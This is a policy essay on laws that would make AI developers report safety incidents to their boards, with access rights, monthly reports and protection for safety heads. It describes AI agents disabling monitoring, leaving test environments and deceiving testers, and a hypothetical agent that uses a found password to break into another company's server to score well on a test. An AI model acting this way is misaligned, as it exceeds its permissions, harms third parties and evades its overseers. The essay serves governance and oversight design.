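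Wells Fargo's directors needed a simple count. AI developers can also track how many test runs ended with a model disabling its logs, how many alerts staff closed without stopping the work, and how long each warning took to reach an executive. These numbers wouldn't measure how dangerous a model is, but a director could see when a number rose and ask why one had disappeared from the board's papers.

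## Which access rights and reporting duties would a statute need?

An AI developer could copy a large bank's reporting arrangements and later drop them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had already weakened promises in their safety frameworks without clearly explaining why. A statute would make the reporting arrangements harder to drop. But most proposals published so far would give the government more information about AI risks and leave directors dependent on management for theirs.

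### Fan and Nguyen's safety committee

The main exception is a 2025 proposal by the law professors Fan and Nguyen that state corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. Companies could recruit them from universities, AI laboratories and the rest of the private sector, perhaps from a list on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade group.

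The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen don't give the committee the power to halt training or a release.

The proposed committee would rely on experts inside and outside the company to keep up with AI's risks and benefits, but would have no right to inspect records, and managers would have no duty to report to it. The inside experts would work for management, and the outside experts would see only what management allowed. Such a committee at OpenAI in 2022 might still have learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

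Fan and Nguyen take listed companies, with their audit, pay and nominating committees, as their model. The federal rule they cite mainly makes companies disclose whether they have these committees, so it's a weaker precedent than they suggest, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does require independent audit committees. A rule for start-ups also would not cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. And because it would be state law, a company that disliked it could reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.

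The best part of the proposal is its requirement for three experts, who could read a test log without an executive to explain it. But there may not be enough independent experts, since the 12 companies that have published safety frameworks would need 36, and many of the obvious candidates have worked for one of the 12 or own shares in a rival. A law could more realistically require one expert director at each company and give the committee technical staff.

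### Bills that inform the government

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess their risk management continuously. Developers would have to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and summarise the risks of internal deployment every three months.

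The bill would give auditors and assessors timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. These outsiders would therefore have a clearer right to question an engineer than the company's own directors do. The bill's sections on transparency and verification don't give the board a role. The licensed assessor would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, but the developer's copy could go to an executive rather than the board.

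Other proposals have the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). PYMNTS relays a report that Nathaniel Moran, one of the act's sponsors, also favoured a separate incident-reporting bill because a narrow bill might pass sooner. Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

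Rules about boards may be easier to pass than most AI rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI bills, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Six developers have already agreed in the White House accord that a board committee should receive safety reports, so a law that specified the reports would build on that agreement.

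States may not be free to pass such a law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include audits and incident reporting. A state could argue that a duty to inform directors belongs to corporate law, but developers would probably challenge it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan proposed in November to let stricter state laws survive, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it's unclear what form the party's work on AI will take. A federal law would have the advantage of covering a developer wherever it was incorporated.

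### Regular reports

At Wells Fargo, someone deleted the number of dismissed employees from a board paper, and no rule required the number to be there. German law fixes the subjects and intervals of management's reports to the supervisory board, but the subjects are mostly financial. A statute for AI developers could require a monthly report to the safety committee that always covered:

- each model in internal use, and what it may do without a person's approval
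- how often each version disabled its monitoring, left its test environment or deceived its testers, next to the figures for earlier versions
- alerts that staff closed without stopping the work
- tests that staff planned but didn't run
- changes to any test, threshold or definition, with the reason

The last two items are there because managers can avoid a bad result without lying about it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed the assumptions behind a worrying calculation, and a manager at an AI developer could do the same or cancel a test.

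Directors already receive more paper than they can read, so a new report could easily make things worse. This one would be short, perhaps two pages of figures in the same order every month, and would go only to the committee. A director who had seen the table five times would notice a missing row, whereas an omission from a 294-page board pack is much harder to spot. Managers might concentrate on the listed figures and neglect everything else, so the committee should be able to add items whenever it likes, and a regulator could revise the legal minimum every year.

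### Events that can't wait for a meeting

The statute would need to set reporting deadlines in hours for some events. Under a 72-hour limit, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have heard about the security incident of 5 July 2026 by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is better than waiting for certainty, but somebody still has to decide whether the facts amount to a critical incident, and warnings tend to be delayed or go no further at that point. A duty to inform the board would work better if it were triggered by a list of plain facts that an on-call engineer could recognise. The list could include a model connecting to a system outside its test environment, a model switching off its monitoring, the theft of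 a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a decision to restart a test after a security incident. It could also include management overruling the head of safety, and any report to a regulator.

The list must include incidents that occur during tests, because the attack on Hugging Face began in one. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the FRONTIER Act's clause on deceptive models excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception. These exclusions make some sense for a government department, which would otherwise receive a report every time a model did what its testers asked. A duty to inform the board could instead exempt only behaviour that testers had asked for and whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

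Many notices would be false alarms, but 40 one-page notices a year would give the committee only about a seventh as many pages as one average board pack. A cluster of false alarms might also be worth knowing about, because it could mean that the company's test environments were badly built.

### A single director's questions

Directors may need individual access rights because only one of them may suspect a problem. Germany lets a single supervisory board member demand a report from management, and Delaware lets a single director inspect records. A statute could give each member of a safety committee both rights. Management would have ten days to answer a written question, and the answer would go to the whole committee so that no member could use questions to collect information privately.

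A developer's directors should be able to question staff, as Japan's company auditors can. A statute could let them, or advisers acting for them, interview anyone who ran, reviewed or supervised a test, without a manager in the room. It would also have to protect employees who approach a director on their own initiative, because it isn't clear that California's SB 53 does.

Executives can reasonably object that interviewing staff draws directors into management. An engineer may treat a director's question as an instruction, and a director who enjoys the work may start designing experiments. The statute could let directors question staff but forbid individual directors from giving staff instructions. A director who wanted something done differently would have to raise it with management or put it to a vote. Committee members could also tell management about an interview within a few days of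 holding it, unless it concerned management's own conduct. Some friction would remain, but that seems acceptable because directors would otherwise learn about a test only from the people whose product it might delay.

### Secrets and missing records

A director with access to incident logs could leak them, and a director's laptop may be easier to steal from than the company's servers. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem for auditors by letting developers require them to read sensitive material on the premises and restrict the notes and copies they make. The same rules would suit directors. Directors would rarely need access to a model's weights, the most valuable thing to steal, because a board could answer most of its questions from test results and logs. The company could also withhold technical details from a director with a financial interest in a competitor.

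Executives can use security rules as an excuse to refuse directors access. The FRONTIER Act requires the licensed assessor's report to describe any material limit on what the assessor could see. A statute could set a similar rule for directors by requiring the committee's minutes to record each refusal and the reason for it. Executives might then be more reluctant to refuse access, because a judge could later read the minutes.

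A harder problem is that staff may respond to these rules by writing less down. If engineers know that directors may read their messages, and that a plaintiff's lawyers may read them later, they'll have the important conversations in person. A statute could partly prevent this by requiring certain records. The company would have to keep automatic logs of what its models did, an engineer who closed an alert would have to write a sentence explaining why, and nobody could use disappearing messages to discuss an incident. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers keep assessment reports and the material behind them for at least five years.

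Legislators could go further and bar the use of these records in lawsuits. This would make engineers more candid, but it would also hide evidence from people injured by a model. The FRONTIER Act takes a more modest step by exempting assessment material held by the Commerce Department from freedom of information requests. A similar exemption seems about right for a safety committee's papers if a regulator obtained them.

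### Money for advice, and the cost to smaller companies

A director who can't interpret a log gains little from access to it. Fan and Nguyen would let the committee rely on experts, and a statute could make the company pay for the ones the committee chooses, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already does for the advisers to listed companies' audit committees. Two or three technical staff who worked for the committee could study the monthly figures and tell directors which ones to worry about. Investigations can also require computing power, and METR had to use OpenAI's credits when it investigated the company's agents. The committee's budget should cover computing power so that it can rerun a test if it doubts the result.

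Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns in Keith's article that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would spare start-ups by applying its transparency rules only to the largest AI developers. The FRONTIER Act uses size tiers. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

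If a safety committee with its own staff and budget cost $5 million a year, it would add 1.5% to the AI development spending of a developer at the bottom of the large tier, which spends about $333 million a year. At the bottom of the very large tier, it would add 0.15%. Developers in both tiers could afford this, and a small start-up would pay nothing.

The revenue thresholds are a mistake for this purpose, however. A developer that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would fall outside both tiers, even if it had built a highly dangerous model. It would deploy its models only internally, so no customers could notice a problem, and its directors would need help more than most directors. A threshold based only on spending or computing power would include this developer.

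### Protecting the head of safety

A report's candor depends on the person who writes it. At a large American bank, the chief executive may be able to dismiss the chief risk officer without the risk committee's consent. American mutual funds have a stronger rule. Since 2004, a fund's board, including a majority of its independent directors, has had to approve the chief compliance officer's appointment, pay and removal.

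A developer's head of safety could have the same protection if the law required the safety committee's consent to dismiss her, cut her pay or transfer her. The committee should interview her alone before deciding. The law would also need a deadline for filling the post, to prevent a long vacancy like the one at Silicon Valley Bank. It should cover her team too, since management could leave her in the post but move her best testers to another project. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would examine how much authority a developer gives the senior staff who carry out its safety framework, but it wouldn't stop the developer from dismissing them.

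A chief executive worried about being stuck with someone incompetent could still suspend her immediately for misconduct and ask the committee to agree to her dismissal. If he couldn't persuade any of the independent directors that she was bad at her job, his assessment of her might be wrong.

### False reports and directors' liability

In Germany, misleading the supervisory board about a safety test probably isn't a crime. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers for false statements to the public and the government. In a published report on a new model, for example, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about the subjects the report must cover. The fine for each violation of this rule can reach $1 million a day, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

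Wording that covers false impressions would be especially useful in a law on board reports. Wells Fargo's figure of 230 dismissals was accurate but badly misleading, so a ban on only false statements wouldn't have covered it.

A fine on the company may not deter the executive who drafted the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executives of listed companies certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison for up to ten years. A developer's chief executive and head of safety could sign the monthly safety report on similar terms, perhaps losing a bonus for carelessness and facing heavier penalties only for deliberate deception. Severe penalties for honest omissions would lead executives to protect themselves by including everything, and the committee would again receive 294 pages.

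Directors fear that having access to more information will expose them to more blame for ignoring it, so good candidates with other offers might decline a board seat. A statute could protect directors who asked questions, took advice and acted in good faith on what they learned, even if they turned out to be wrong. It shouldn't protect a director who read about a serious danger and deliberately ignored it.

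The FRONTIER Act would make its licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it would be a bad rule for directors, who can act on a dangerous model and need a reason to do so.

### Observers and trustees

A statute that gave these rights only to directors would exclude some of the people with the most responsibility for safety, such as Anthropic's trustees and Zico Kolter, who is only an observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company.

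The law could instead define the holders of these rights by what they do. Anyone with formal power to halt a release, or to elect a majority of the board for a purpose other than profit, would receive the monthly reports and urgent notices and could ask questions. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general already does something similar by giving Kolter most of the papers that directors get. The definition would leave out an observer appointed by an investor, who might have a stake in a rival developer.

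Observers and trustees may not owe the company the same duties as directors, which makes leaks a bigger concern. They would have to accept a duty of secrecy in return for access. In Germany, a supervisory board member who discloses company secrets can go to prison. A similar penalty in the statute would make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't trust its trustees with a test result.

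### When management refuses

Rick Fowler waited about 18 months for a California court to order his company to show him its records. A right of access to safety records needs a much faster remedy, such as a private hearing within one week and a decision within two weeks. Management would have to justify any refusal, as it already must in Delaware.

Judges may struggle to decide whether a director needs a particular log. A regulator with technical staff could decide this better, and it could order the company to hand over the log while the dispute continued. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A statute could give a safety committee the right to make the same referral. Italy's statutory auditors can already go to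 court when they reasonably suspect serious irregularities.

If a chief executive refused to give the committee a log, reporting the refusal to the government would probably end its working relationship with him, so directors would rarely do it. The right to report could still be useful even if directors never used it, since an executive who knew that a regulator might read his refusal would have a reason to hand over the log.

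### An agent leaves its test environment

A hypothetical incident shows how much difference these rules might make. The developer is a Delaware company that has a safety committee, is large enough to be covered by SB 53, and follows the White House accord. In March 2027, during a coding test, one of its AI agents finds a password, uses it to enter another company's server, copies a file that helps with the task, and finishes with a good score.

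| Date in 2027 | Under today's rules | Under the proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A monitoring tool raises an alert. The on-call engineer blames a fault in the test environment and lets the test continue. | He does the same, but he has to write down his reason. A connection outside the test environment is a listed event, so the committee must hear about it within 72 hours. |
| 5 March | Testing continues. | The committee's chair receives a one-page notice. |
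| 8 March | Testing continues. | The committee's technical adviser reads the log at the company's office, questions the engineer and finds that the server belongs to someone else. |
| 9 March | Testing continues. | The committee meets. Management stops the test and warns the other company. |
| 11 March | A second engineer recognises the server's address. Her team lead asks for a repeat. | Staff check other tests for the same weakness. |
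| 25 March | The repeat confirms the problem. Executives stop the test and warn the other company. | The committee receives a written account of the cause. |
| 20 April | Directors read a paragraph about it at their quarterly meeting. | The committee reports to the full board. |

Under the proposed rules, directors would learn of the incident after three days instead of 49, and the company whose server the agent entered would get its warning 16 days sooner.

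No current rule clearly requires anyone to tell the board earlier. Nobody has died or been injured, and the agent wasn't deceiving its developer, so SB 53 probably doesn't require the company to report the incident to the state. The second engineer could use SB 53's internal process, but she may doubt that the danger is large enough, and the company could save her warning for its next quarterly update. Reports to the accord's committee have no deadline. A director could have demanded the logs on 3 March, but had no reason to.

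The FRONTIER Act might help the government more than the board. If the break-in counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour reporting period would probably start with the second engineer's discovery on 11 March, and the Commerce Department would hear about it by 14 March. The directors could still hear nothing until their meeting on 20 April.

The proposed rules work in this example because the on-call engineer only has to recognise that the agent connected to something outside, without having to understand what he has seen. A tired engineer might still fail to send the notice, so the monitoring tool should automatically copy such alerts to the committee's staff. The example also assumes that management agrees to stop the test. If management refused, the committee could order a halt if it had directive power, and would otherwise have to go to the full board or the regulator.

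### Facts nobody has, and directors who don't act

If the monitoring tool had raised no alert on 2 March, the two columns would be identical until the second engineer recognised the address on 11 March. The committee would then have heard by 14 March, still more than five weeks before the quarterly meeting. If she hadn't looked at the log either, the committee would have heard nothing until the other company noticed the intrusion. A reporting duty can't reveal what nobody in the company knows, so even under a perfect reporting law, Anthropic's directors wouldn't have learned of the break-ins by its models before managers discovered them.

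A statute can make it more likely that someone discovers a problem with a model by funding searches of old logs and requiring managers to disclose which tests they didn't run. Reporting duties may also do some harm, because people who must report whatever they find have a reason to look less carefully. An internal audit unit that searched a random sample of logs each month would reduce that temptation, though a model that hides its actions well could fool the auditors too.

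These rights also can't help when a board has the facts and does nothing with them. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee met often in 2022 but didn't prevent the collapse. A statute could require a committee to respond in writing to each serious notice within 14 days, the time the FRONTIER Act gives a developer to answer its assessor. That would make it harder for directors to let a warning pass without comment, but they could still write that they had noted the matter and were satisfied with management's response.

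At Meta or SpaceX, the chief executive could replace directors who did act. A law could require him to publish his reasons for removing a member of the safety committee and allow the removed director to publish a reply, but he could still choose a successor who asked fewer questions.
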